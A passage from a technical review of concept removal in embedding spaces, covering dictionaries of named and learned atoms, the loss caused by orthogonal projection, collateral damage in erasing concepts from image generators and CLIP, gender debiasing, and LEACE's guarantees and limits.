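Narrower terms behave differently. Write tabby = cat + s, where s is the part specific to tabbies and is perpendicular to "cat". If "cat" has length 1 and s has length 0.5, the cosine between "cat" and "tabby" is 0.89. Removing "tabby" leaves

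0.2 · cat − 0.8 · s

This vector has a cosine of 0.45 with "cat" and zero with "tabby". It mostly means "not a tabby", so a query for cats would stop matching one kind of cat. Removing five such types would delete 95% of the squared length of "cat" if the parts specific to each type were perpendicular to one another.

CLIP embeddings can't fit this geometry exactly, because the condition makes a narrower concept's vector longer than its parent's, and CLIP scales all vectors to length one. But the warning about narrower terms still applies as long as the cosine similarity between a concept and its types is high.

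The similarity limit should remove many of these terms. With Gemini's lists, it was 0.85 or lower in eight of the nine combinations, so a term with a cosine of 0.89 would be dropped even though the prompt asks for such terms. For AttentionCAM on CLIP with GPT-OSS's lists, however, the limit was 1.0, which drops nothing. That combination gained 11.3 points, about half of the 22.5 it gained with class names. Narrower terms could partly explain the smaller gain, but the number of atoms also differed, and Bilgiç and colleagues didn't test the three groups of terms separately.

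The atoms in Nguyen and colleagues' own dictionary are such differences. Removing "dog minus mammal" from "cat" would keep what the two animals share. This could help with an edit that should leave related concepts intact, but it would do little for heatmaps, where the shared part is the problem. Nguyen and colleagues designed their method to explain classifications, not to remove concepts.

### Dictionaries learned from data

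A sparse autoencoder finds atoms without a word list. It is a small network that compresses an embedding x into a sparse code and then rebuilds the embedding:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + b′

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, D and the two offsets b and b′ to make x̂ close to x while holding most entries of the code a at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the k largest values. The columns of D are the atoms. They have no names, so a researcher has to work out what the images or texts that activate each atom most strongly have in common.

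The objective resembles the Lasso, except that the dictionary is learned and the encoder estimates the code in a single step instead of solving an optimisation problem for each embedding. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond SAEs* that this shortcut makes the codes less accurate. They generated artificial data from 3,072 known directions in 768 dimensions and trained a standard autoencoder on it. Its atoms closely matched the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true codes. Solving the optimisation problem with the same atoms raised the correlation to 0.98.

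With 12,288 true directions, the atoms themselves were wrong. Their average cosine similarity with the true directions fell to 0.37, and better codes no longer helped. A real model may well represent that many concepts.

### Would a second training run find the same atoms?

If two runs on the same data produce different atoms, at least some of the atoms reflect the training procedure rather than the embedding model. Choi and colleagues trained each autoencoder three times from different random starting points, using embeddings from CLIP and three other models. They then paired up the atoms from different runs and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. The average was about 0.71 for the six existing types of autoencoder.

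The paper's own method, ConSDL, solves a Lasso problem for every example during training and then refits the selected weights without the penalty. It also penalises atoms that are active together and point in similar directions. This raised the average cosine to 0.84. The best existing method was only about 2% behind on this measure, so the improvement in the atoms is smaller than the comparison with the average suggests. ConSDL had a clearer advantage on the codes, where it beat the best alternative by 13%.

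The penalty on similar atoms was essential for preventing duplicates. Without it, 5,564 of the 12,288 atoms learned from CLIP were duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was applied. The version with duplicates still scored higher for consistency (0.85 against 0.78), because copies make it easier to find a match. A high consistency score is therefore only meaningful together with a count of duplicates.

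Duplicate dictionary entries are harmless for orthogonal projection, since removing a direction removes every copy of it. They cause problems for subtraction by coefficient, as near-synonyms in a word list do, because the sparse code can have its weight on a copy that the user hasn't marked for removal.

A finer dictionary creates similar work because it can split one concept across several atoms. Choi and colleagues found that a single "beer bottle" atom in a standard autoencoder corresponded to five atoms in ConSDL, for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass, so removing beer bottles would mean finding all five. In a larger ConSDL dictionary, one atom for golden retrievers became six, including atoms for fur, tails and puppies. What counts as one concept therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

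Choi and colleagues tested only small models. In their artificial data, dictionaries that were more similar across runs were usually also closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. CLIP has no known true dictionary to compare with, and two runs could make the same mistake.

### Using labels to learn the atoms

If the images are labelled, there is no need to guess what an atom means. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives each label its own group of 5 to 20 atoms. During training, a group may have non-zero weights only if its label applies to the image. The weights can't be negative, so the atoms for "animal" form a cone, and different kinds of animal can occupy different parts of it.

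They tested this by searching for images that share one chosen concept with a query image. The score is the mean average precision of the first 20 results, here for one version of CLIP on MS COCO:

| Query embedding | Same general label, such as "animal" | Same specific label, such as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| SpLiCE, using the words closest to the label | 0.68 | 0.54 |
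| SLiCC | 0.93 | 0.74 |

SLiCC learned only from the general labels, but its "animal" component kept enough detail to find dogs. Selecting words from SpLiCE's list worked worse than not filtering. However, SLiCC learned from 20,000 labelled images from the same dataset, while SpLiCE had none. When CLIP supplied the labels, SLiCC's scores fell to 0.89 and 0.67, so the improvement on specific labels disappeared.

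The best way to extract the component depended on the data. One method fits the embedding with the "animal" atoms alone, which keeps whatever animals share with the other things in the picture. The other fits the atoms for all the picture's labels together, which assigns the shared part more strictly. Fitting "animal" alone was better for specific labels on COCO (0.74 against 0.66), while fitting all the labels together was better on artificial collages of unrelated pictures (0.56 against 0.52). The surroundings probably help to identify the animal in a natural photograph, which they can't do in a random collage.

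Subtracting a concept's component from the embedding deletes the concept. Li, Phan and colleagues illustrate this with example pictures but don't measure how well it works.

### Aligning images and texts first

Atoms made from text are a poor fit for image embeddings, partly because of the modality gap. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) addresses this with canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that finds directions in two sets of data along which paired items vary together. It applies the method to images paired with their captions, turns the image directions into atoms, and matches each atom to the ImageNet class with the most similar average embedding, using each class once. It then decomposes new images with a Lasso.

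The results on 500 ImageNet classes differ sharply from SpLiCE's:

| | SCoCCA | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between rebuilt and original embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Classification accuracy of rebuilt embedding | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fall in the class's probability after deleting its atom | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Share of the code's energy in its ten largest atoms | 0.30 | 0.89 |

SCoCCA's drawback, shown in the last row, is that it spreads the explanation of an image over many atoms, whereas SpLiCE uses a handful of words. SCoCCA classified best with about half of its weights non-zero, and a code like that is hard to read even if every atom has a name. The deletion test favours SCoCCA because its atoms were learned from ImageNet and matched to the classes that the test deletes. SpLiCE had to express the same classes in general vocabulary, where deleting one word leaves others with similar meanings.

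GRACE addresses the same problem more cautiously. It keeps the named atoms and learns a rotation that moves them all towards the image embeddings without changing the angles between them. Peirone and colleagues compared this rotation with no adjustment and with an unrestricted linear map, using a list of 700 terms. They measured agreement with the original embedding by how often a text query retrieved the same video when the rebuilt embedding was used instead.

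| Adjustment of the atoms | Agreement with the original embedding | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 0.54 |
| Rotation | 77.9% | 0.51 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 0.48 |

Atoms that can move more freely fit the model better, but their weights match how people see the videos less closely. The rotation achieves most of the possible improvement in fit with about half of the loss in readability.

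### Named or learned?

Named atoms are the natural choice for cleaning a text query because they come from the same encoder as the query, the user usually knows which concepts to exclude, and anyone can read the list and spot a bad entry such as "tabby". A short list seems to be enough. Results so far have been best with about five to ten distractors and no synonyms or narrower terms, though the evidence on the number comes from a single heatmap method.

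Learned atoms have an advantage in image embeddings and language model activations because they can capture the many features that have no short name. But they must be labelled after they are learned, and removing a mislabelled atom deletes the wrong thing, with no visible sign of the error in the dictionary. Existing labels reduce this risk. Without them, DACO's compromise of starting from named concepts and relabelling the trained atoms seems sensible.

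## What useful meaning is lost when a shared direction is removed?

Removing "dog" and other distractors can also remove part of "cat". How much is lost depends on the number of distractors and the cosines between all the concepts, including "cat". If these cosines are all equal, the loss has an exact formula.

### The loss when all cosines are equal

Suppose that the wanted embedding t and k distractors d₁ to d_k all have length one, and that any two of these vectors have the same cosine c. Orthogonal projection subtracts the weighted sum of distractors that lies closest to t. The distractors are interchangeable here, so each of them gets the same weight a, and the residual is

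t − a(d₁ + … + d_k)

The residual has to be perpendicular to every distractor. Since d₁ has an inner product of 1 with itself and c with each of the other k − 1 distractors, this means

c − a(1 + (k − 1)c) = 0

and therefore

a = c / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The subtracted part is perpendicular to the residual, so its squared length equals its inner product with t, which is kac. The share of t's squared length that the projection removes is therefore

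k c² / (1 + (k − 1)c)

| Distractors | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 53% | 88% |
| 20 | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| Limit | 30% | 60% | 90% |

When the cosine c is 0.6, a single distractor causes more than half of the greatest possible loss. That limit equals c because each vector in this arrangement has a component shared by all of them, with squared length c, and a component of its own that is perpendicular to everything else. Distractors can't remove t's own component, so at least 40% of t's squared length remains.

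Real lists are less regular and can remove more. If the distractors have a cosine of c with the wanted concept but b with one another, the same steps give

k c² / (1 + (k − 1)b)

If each distractor has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the wanted concept (c) and 0.5 with every other distractor (b), removing five distractors removes 60% of the wanted concept's squared length. Adding more distractors raises the loss towards a limit of 72%. The loss is larger when each distractor overlaps with a different part of the wanted concept. This is probably true of the lists that language models wrote for OSP, because Bilgiç and colleagues asked for several kinds of distractor. For example, "goat", "pasture" and "livestock" each share something different with "sheep".

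### What rescaling hides

OSP rescales its residual to length one, so a query that lost 9% of its squared length ends up as long as one that lost 90%. The cleaned vector therefore doesn't show how much the projection removed. Recording the residual's length before rescaling would preserve that information.

The noise that rescaling enlarges can become a large part of the query. Suppose that 5% of the squared length of "sheep" comes from accidents of wording that no distractor shares. Removing five distractors at a cosine of 0.6 leaves 47% of the squared length, and the noise makes up 11% of what remains. At a cosine of 0.9, only 12% remains, and the noise makes up 42% of it.

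### Filler or meaning?

Whether the loss matters depends on what is removed, which the percentage lost doesn't show. Losing the component common to nearly all texts may be harmless or even useful. But "sheep" can lose useful meaning if what it shares with "goat" and "dog" is removed, because being an animal is part of what a sheep is.

As an example, suppose that half of the squared length of "sheep" is common to all texts, a quarter means "animal", and a quarter is specific to sheep. Other animals have the same split. Unrelated things, such as sofas and cars, consist half of the common component and half of features of their own. The table shows what the query for "sheep" consists of after removing five distractors of either kind:

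| | Original | Five unrelated things removed | Five other animals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all texts | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| "Animal" | 25% | 43% | 0.3% |
| Specific to sheep | 25% | 43% | 84% |
| Distractors' own features, with negative weights | 0% | 12% | 15% |
| Squared length lost | 0% | 42% | 70% |

Removing the unrelated concepts takes away 42% of the query's squared length but still improves the query, because almost all of what is lost isn't useful. Removing the other animal concepts deletes the meaning "animal" almost completely. The query still works for telling a sheep from a dog in a photograph that contains both, but in a search through millions of photographs it might also match a woollen jumper.

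Mean-centring before the projection would help to tell the two kinds of loss apart. Any length lost afterwards would come from something that only certain concepts share. In this example, the five unrelated things would then remove no length, while the five animals would remove 42%.

### How deleting one concept changes the score of another

Subtracting a concept in proportion to its coefficient changes the score of every query that overlaps with that concept. Lin and colleagues prove bounds on these changes for ICED, their method for making CLIP forget a concept.

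The theorem uses the same split of an embedding as before, U + K + r, into unwanted atoms, other atoms and a residual. It makes these assumptions:

- All atoms have length one, all weights are non-negative, and the residual is no longer than ε.
- A text query for the unwanted concept has an inner product of at least α (the alignment) with every unwanted atom, and of at most β in absolute value with every other atom.
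- A text query for some other concept has an inner product of at most η (the overlap) in absolute value with every unwanted atom.

Both queries have length one. If the unwanted atoms have a total weight of w and the others a total weight of w′, then deleting U

- lowers the unwanted score by at least αw;
- changes the other concept's score by at most ηw;
- leaves an unwanted score of at most βw′ + ε in absolute value.

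Deleting U changes a query's score by exactly the query's inner product with U, which is a weighted sum of its inner products with the unwanted atoms. This gives the first two bounds. The third follows in the same way from K + r, the part that remains.

If the alignment is 1, the overlap is 0.6 and the weight is 0.5, the unwanted score falls by at least 0.5 and the other score changes by at most 0.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that deletion is selective when the alignment is much larger than the overlap, and harder when concepts overlap heavily. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for neighbouring concepts such as "cat" and "dog".

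The bound on the remaining unwanted score is weaker still. If β is 0.6, the other atoms' weights total 0.5, and the residual has length 0.3, the bound is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that the deletion was certain to remove. Residuals can also be much longer. Gordon and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.58 for SpLiCE's reconstructions. For embeddings of length one, this implies a residual length of at least 0.81, so the bound is also at least 0.81 and rules out almost nothing.

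A change in another concept's score can be a correction rather than damage. In the red-apple example, subtracting "red" lowered the score for "apple" from 1.6 to 1, which is what "apple" scores alone. Under the theorem, this correction counts as a side effect. The theorem also applies to embeddings after an exact deletion, while ICED trains an encoder to approximate such embeddings and can remove too much or too little.

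ICED's experiments provide little evidence about how removing a concept affects related concepts that weren't listed as ones to keep. In the ImageNet tests, the classes to be kept included the forgotten class's closest relatives, and the fine-tuning used images of them. In one published example, a search for monkeys still found other kinds of monkey after ICED removed marmosets, but those kinds were among the classes that the training protected.

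### Damage to neighbours in image generators

The largest tests of collateral damage come from image generators. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then prompted it for related concepts that should have survived, such as tigers and cheetahs after erasing "cat". A CLIP classifier checked whether the images showed what the prompt named. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Lower is better in the first column, which shows how often the classifier still recognised the erased object, and higher is better in the others.

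| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Artists with a similar style | The other half of a pair, such as "sun" and "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least damage to neighbouring concepts but also erased the least. The four methods that erased objects more thoroughly each reduced accuracy on similar-looking objects by about 20 points. The worst result was on closely related categories, such as guppies and koi after "goldfish" was removed, where Receler reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 36.7%. Eleven people who compared pictures from before and after erasure also preferred the originals, so the damage is less likely to be just an artefact of the classifier.

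*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that shared directions are involved. The researchers tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. It fell most for concepts whose CLIP text embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to that of the erased concept. In one example, none of the methods could produce a blue chair after erasing "blue couch", as expected if the two phrases share components for "blue" and "furniture".

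Attributes also ended up on the wrong object more often after erasure. Saha and colleagues asked for pictures of an object with some attribute next to an unrelated object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After the bench was erased, some of the birds were wooden. Across their tests, a CLIP classifier found the attribute on the unrelated object in 35% of pictures before erasure and 52% to 61% afterwards.

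Neither benchmark shows that removing a shared direction is what damages similar concepts. Most of these methods retrain the generator or edit its weights, and crude training could cause the same damage without any projection. The results show that removing a concept puts similar concepts at risk, but the figures don't apply to OSP or to subtraction by coefficient.

### Related concepts can share learned atoms

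A sparse autoencoder can switch off one concept without affecting others only if different concepts use different atoms. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single atom often represents several related concepts, so switching it off affects all of them. This happens because training favors codes with few active atoms.

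The SAEParate method adds a second training objective, which uses labelled examples to increase the cosine between codes for the same concept and lower it between codes for different concepts. Each code is an average over the picture, with more weight on the regions where the generator attends to the concept's name. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer, which lets it separate concepts that are mixed together in the generator's activations.

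The hardest test was to remove one object in one style, such as cartoon dogs, while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other things. The table compares SAEParate with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and with SalUn, which edits the generator's weights and had the best average among the existing methods. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

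| | SAeUron | SalUn | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target combination removed | 63.0 | 42.2 | 94.1 |
| Other objects in the same style kept | 17.0 | 62.5 | 93.5 |
| The same object in other styles kept | 75.8 | 70.9 | 91.7 |
| Unrelated combinations kept | 71.9 | 87.3 | 98.8 |
| Average | 56.9 | 65.7 | 94.5 |

SAeUron removed nearly all of the cartoon style along with the cartoon dogs, while SAEParate kept the style. In a separate analysis of object classes, no two classes shared any of the atoms SAEParate selected for removal. An ablation on removing single objects suggests that SAEParate's new objective and extra layer both matter. The ordinary autoencoder removed 58.1% of targets, the new objective alone raised this to 83.8%, and adding the extra layer raised it to 95.6%. Adding only the extra layer to the ordinary autoencoder lowered the removal rate to 47.6%.

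This is strong evidence that shared atoms cause collateral damage, because Kim and colleagues kept the rest of SAeUron's procedure nearly unchanged. The separation presumably works by representing "cartoon" with different atoms for dogs and for flowers, so deleting one set leaves the other in place.

A drawback of SAEParate is that it needs labels for the concepts it separates. Its training on the combined task also gave extra weight to pairs that share only an object or only a style, which is the distinction the test measures. Kim and colleagues report that the method also improved the removal of styles absent from training, so the benefit isn't limited to labelled concepts. When SAEParate removed single objects, accuracy on styles was slightly lower than with SAeUron, at 94.3% compared with 95.6%.

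### Gender and other social attributes

Researchers who remove gender from embeddings face the same trade-off, usually with a few estimated directions instead of a list of names. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) studies this in vision-language models. Projecting out five directions made the chosen attribute much harder for a classifier to recover, while accuracy on other attributes changed by less than 1% in most cases. Projecting out more began to remove information the models needed for their tasks, because the later directions overlapped more with other attributes.

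Older word embeddings show a similar pattern. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) applied principal component analysis to gender in three of them. Most of the direct bias, the tendency of supposedly neutral words to lean towards one gender, lay along the first component. Removing further components increasingly distorted the geometry of the space but reduced direct bias much less than removing the first. Subtler associations between groups of words were spread over too many dimensions for a small set of directions to contain them.

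Removing gender from embeddings used for classification seems to do much less damage than removing a concept from an image generator. One reason may be that gender has less in common with most other attributes than "cat" has with "tiger". The damage is also measured differently, and a classifier trained on the edited embeddings can compensate for changes that would spoil a generated picture.

For some words and pictures, gender is part of the meaning. A caption for a photograph of a pregnant woman should probably say "woman", while a caption for a person seen from behind shouldn't specify a gender. *BioPro* (2025) therefore projects gender out of an embedding only if the embedding's component along the gender directions is below a threshold, and leaves explicitly gendered images unchanged. But if a model encodes gender strongly in the embedding of an ambiguous picture, that component exceeds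 the threshold and the embedding keeps its bias.

Another way to protect meaning is to estimate the direction from examples that don't contain that meaning. Many languages give every noun a grammatical gender, even words like "table" that have nothing to do with men or women. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) estimates the grammatical direction from inanimate nouns only. Removing this direction almost closed the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns. A direction estimated from pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" would have mixed grammar with meaning, and removing it would have damaged both.

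### Removing less

The simplest remedy is to leave out distractors that are too similar to the wanted concept, as OSP does. With a cosine limit of 0.5, no single distractor can remove more than 25% of the wanted concept's squared length, but several together can remove much more. Twenty distractors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the wanted concept and 0.25 with one another remove 87%. The limit also excludes the closest distractors and can still let synonyms through. Stopping the projection when the residual becomes too short would control the total loss, but we still wouldn't know whether the lost part was filler or meaning.

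Partial removal subtracts only a fraction of the shared component. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets users choose this fraction themselves, on the grounds that complete removal may not preserve a word's original meaning. For one distractor with a cosine of 0.6, the options after rescaling are:

| Fraction removed | Cosine with the distractor | Cosine with the original query |
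|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1 |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| All | 0 | 0.80 |

Half-strength removal reduces the query's similarity to the distractor by about two fifths and changes the query very little. This is a good compromise for a cleaner heatmap but a poor one when the unwanted concept is dangerous, because more than half of the similarity remains.

### Protecting named concepts

A more targeted approach is to list the concepts that must be preserved. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) does this for an image generator. It builds on AdaVD, which uses orthogonal projection to remove a concept from the value vectors that each word of the prompt contributes to the picture. AdaVD applies this edit mainly where a value vector is similar to the unwanted concept's. Upman and colleagues argue that the direction AdaVD removes also contains structure that other concepts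 need, such as the general look of a cartoon character.

Their method, CARE, records the values b₁ to b_M of a small set of concepts to be kept and computes a new direction from the unwanted value t:

d = Σ⁻¹ t, where Σ = (b₁b₁ᵀ + … + b_M b_Mᵀ) / M + γI

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions in which the kept concepts are large. CARE then projects out d instead of t. γ controls how strongly CARE protects the kept concepts.

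A small example shows the trade-off. Let "cartoon" be (1, 0) and the only concept to be kept, and let "Snoopy" be (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Removing d at full strength then has these effects on the squared length of each:

| γ | Direction removed | Lost from "cartoon" | Left of "Snoopy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain projection) | (0.60, 0.80) | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | (0.24, 0.97) | 6% | 15% |
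| Close to zero | (0, 1) | 0% | 36% |

Protecting "cartoon" completely leaves all of Snoopy's cartoon component in place, whatever the value of γ, because the two concepts share that component.

Erasing Snoopy with CARE changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators less than erasing him with AdaVD did. FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, was 12% to 23% lower with CARE. CARE also removed Snoopy slightly better, which doesn't follow from the geometry. Upman and colleagues took AdaVD's figures from its earlier evaluation instead of rerunning it, so some of these differences may come from the set-up. The FID values also don't follow similarity of meaning very closely. With AdaVD, erasing Snoopy changed pictures of legislators (6.07) slightly more than pictures of Mickey Mouse (5.72), although this may partly reflect how varied the pictures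 of each subject are.

When CARE had to erase Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it erased Mickey Mouse less thoroughly than AdaVD did. The CLIP score for Mickey Mouse, which measures how well the pictures still match the name, was 26.57 before any erasure. AdaVD lowered it to 19.93, but CARE lowered it only to 22.55. This weaker erasure came with an improvement in the FID for SpongeBob, from 9.34 to 7.47.

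Methods that retrain the model face the same trade-off. When Lin and colleagues gave more weight to the loss that preserves retained images in ICED, accuracy on the other classes rose, but the encoder also gradually recognised more images of the class it was supposed to forget. Amara and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they erased "cat" from an image generator while protecting a growing list of other concepts. Protecting unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, didn't prevent damage to animals similar to cats. Protecting tigers and panthers reduced the damage, though the pictures remained worse than before the erasure, and as the list of similar animals grew, the generator gradually began to produce cats again.

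## Is a concept gone once its direction has been removed?

Someone who removes "dog" from an embedding may want to claim any of three things about the result:

- the embedding's score for the name "dog" is zero;
- no linear classifier can tell from the embedding whether there is a dog;
- the model can no longer recognise or produce dogs.

Orthogonal projection guarantees only the zero score.

### A zero score with the dog still visible

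Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show a dog, and each photograph's embedding has two coordinates. The first lies along the text direction for "dog" and is +1 if there is a dog and −1 if there isn't. The second is +1 if there is grass and −1 if there isn't. Grass appears in 40 of the 50 dog photographs and in 10 of the other 50.

Projecting out "dog" sets the first coordinate, the score for the name, to zero in all 100 photographs. But a classifier that predicts "dog" whenever it detects grass is still right for 80 of them. A classifier could use fur, leads and kennels in the same way. This is probably how a classifier could still partly detect glasses after SpLiCE had removed that concept.

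In CLIP, the cosine similarity between a photograph and a matching text is often so low that projecting out one name's text direction removes only 4% to 9% of the image embedding's squared length. Removing a concept from text queries has a similar limit. *BendVLM* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in vision-language models, notes that a query orthogonal to the text directions for gender can still match pictures of one gender better than those of another.

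### The exact condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* shows that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept from edited embeddings exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that examples with and without the concept have the same mean embedding after editing.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output over the dog photographs equals its output at their mean embedding. If the other photographs have the same mean, the average output is the same for both groups. Training normally minimises a convex loss, and replacing each output with its group's average never increases the average loss. A constant guess is therefore at least as good as any linear classifier. If the means differ, logistic regression can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

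Let s be the covariance between the embedding and the label, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and μ their mean. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE edit for a yes-or-no concept is

r(x) = x − s · (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

Calculating s requires a sample of embeddings labeled by whether they contain the concept. A text direction requires only the concept's name, but the name carries no information about what else varies with the concept. In the example, the text direction is (1, 0) while s is (1, 0.6), because grass has a covariance of 0.6 with dogs. An edit has to send s to zero, but projecting out the text direction leaves (0, 0.6).

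LEACE also moves the embeddings less, in average squared distance, than any other edit that meets the condition. It is generally an oblique projection, because the condition determines only which direction goes to zero, not where the other vectors end up. In the example, LEACE moves the embeddings by 1.36, compared with 1.53 for projecting out s orthogonally. The two edits are the same if the embeddings vary equally in every direction, but CLIP's don't.

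The first coordinate is zero after either edit, and the second becomes:

| Photographs | Number | After projecting out the name | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and grass | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dog, no grass | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Grass, no dog | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

After LEACE, the dog photographs and the others both average zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. However, a rule that answers "dog" for every value above zero is right for 80 of the 100 photographs. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Logistic regression doesn't arrive at the rule because the 20 photographs the rule gets wrong are four times as far from zero as the 80 it gets right. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than "no linear classifier can recover the concept".

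### What LEACE leaves behind

The four values in the last column are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can identify every dog. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this gap on CelebA portraits with CLIP and three other image encoders. They used LEACE to erase one facial attribute at a time, then trained probes, which are classifiers that test what an embedding still contains. The table shows the AUROC, where 50% is chance:

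| Probe | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 50 |
| Linear, on new people | 53.8 to 55.4 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 86.3 to 90.3 |

The first row shows only that the formula works as intended, because LEACE guarantees this result on the data used to fit it. On new data, a linear probe can do slightly better than chance because s is an estimate.

He and colleagues also prove that LEACE can leave linear traces within groups. Among the photographs with grass, those with a dog have a value of 0.4 and those without have 1.6, so a single threshold separates them if we know that there is grass. Some such trace must remain whenever the erased concept is correlated with a task and the embedding still supports a linear classifier for that task.

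This may explain an odd result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies and then used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, even though no linear trace of gender remained in the data as a whole.

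The problem is serious when the correlation is strong. He et al. considered a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays for diagnosing collapsed lungs but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 77.1%. Meanwhile, a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 90.7% to 73.1%. A variant that removes the tube's linear trace within each diagnosis group brought the diagnosis AUROC back up to 86.5%, but attackers could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 76.7%.

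Other extensions of LEACE address different weaknesses. The oblique projection of Holstege and colleagues protects a wanted task but doesn't stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for full statistical independence between the embedding and the concept, working in small steps and tracking how much useful information each step loses. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

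### Projecting class names out of CLIP

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, offer a way to make CLIP forget whole classes without any images or retraining. Their method, CCUP, multiplies every image embedding by one matrix and rescales the result to length one. With the text embeddings of the classes to forget as the columns of F, and those of the classes to keep as the columns of K, the matrix is

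M = (I + μKKᵀ)(I + λFFᵀ + μKKᵀ)⁻¹

Here λ sets the strength of forgetting, and μ (now a number, not a mean) sets the strength of protection for the other classes. M exactly minimises the sum of three penalties: for changing the embedding space, for what remains of the forgotten names, and for altering the kept names. If μ is zero and λ grows without limit, M approaches the orthogonal projection that removes the directions of the forgotten names.

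The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent, which is the share of images for which CLIP gives the correct class name the highest cosine similarity to the image. For the first four datasets, the task was to make CLIP forget 40% of the classes.

| Dataset | Forgotten classes, before | After | Kept classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 82.2 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 75.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.4 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 50.3 |
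| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 83.8 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Oxford Flowers | 71.8 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 40.9 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 25.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 55.4 | 9.3 | 53.8 | 48.6 |

The method changes the scores as intended, with the largest losses among similar classes such as birds and dog breeds. Small differences are weak evidence, because two of the paper's tables give different results (4.8% and 7.6% on the forgotten dogs) for what seem to be the same settings.

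The fall in accuracy to zero doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the forgotten classes. Deleting their names from the list of possible answers would also reduce their accuracy to zero, without changing any embeddings. Random guessing among 120 dog breeds would be right about 0.8% of the time, so an accuracy of exactly zero is below chance. It shows only that the correct name never gets the highest score.

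The information survives the edit. For any finite λ, both factors of M are invertible, so M is too. Multiplying an edited embedding by the inverse of M and rescaling it recovers the original exactly. With λ at 100, μ at zero and one forgotten class, M shrinks the component along the class name to about 1% of its size but doesn't erase it. Even a true projection, the limiting case, would remove only 48 of 512 dimensions for the dogs.

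Mishra and colleagues report no probe that could reveal whether a concept remains after its direction is removed. They do report a "membership inference attack" score. Such an attack normally tests whether an example was in the training data, but their score is the fall in accuracy on forgotten classes minus the fall on kept ones.

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) argues that projecting a model's features at inference leaves its parameters unchanged, so the network still encodes the class and the projection only blocks the output. It therefore uses the projection as a training target, much as ICED uses its edited reconstructions.

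### Recoverable doesn't always mean remembered

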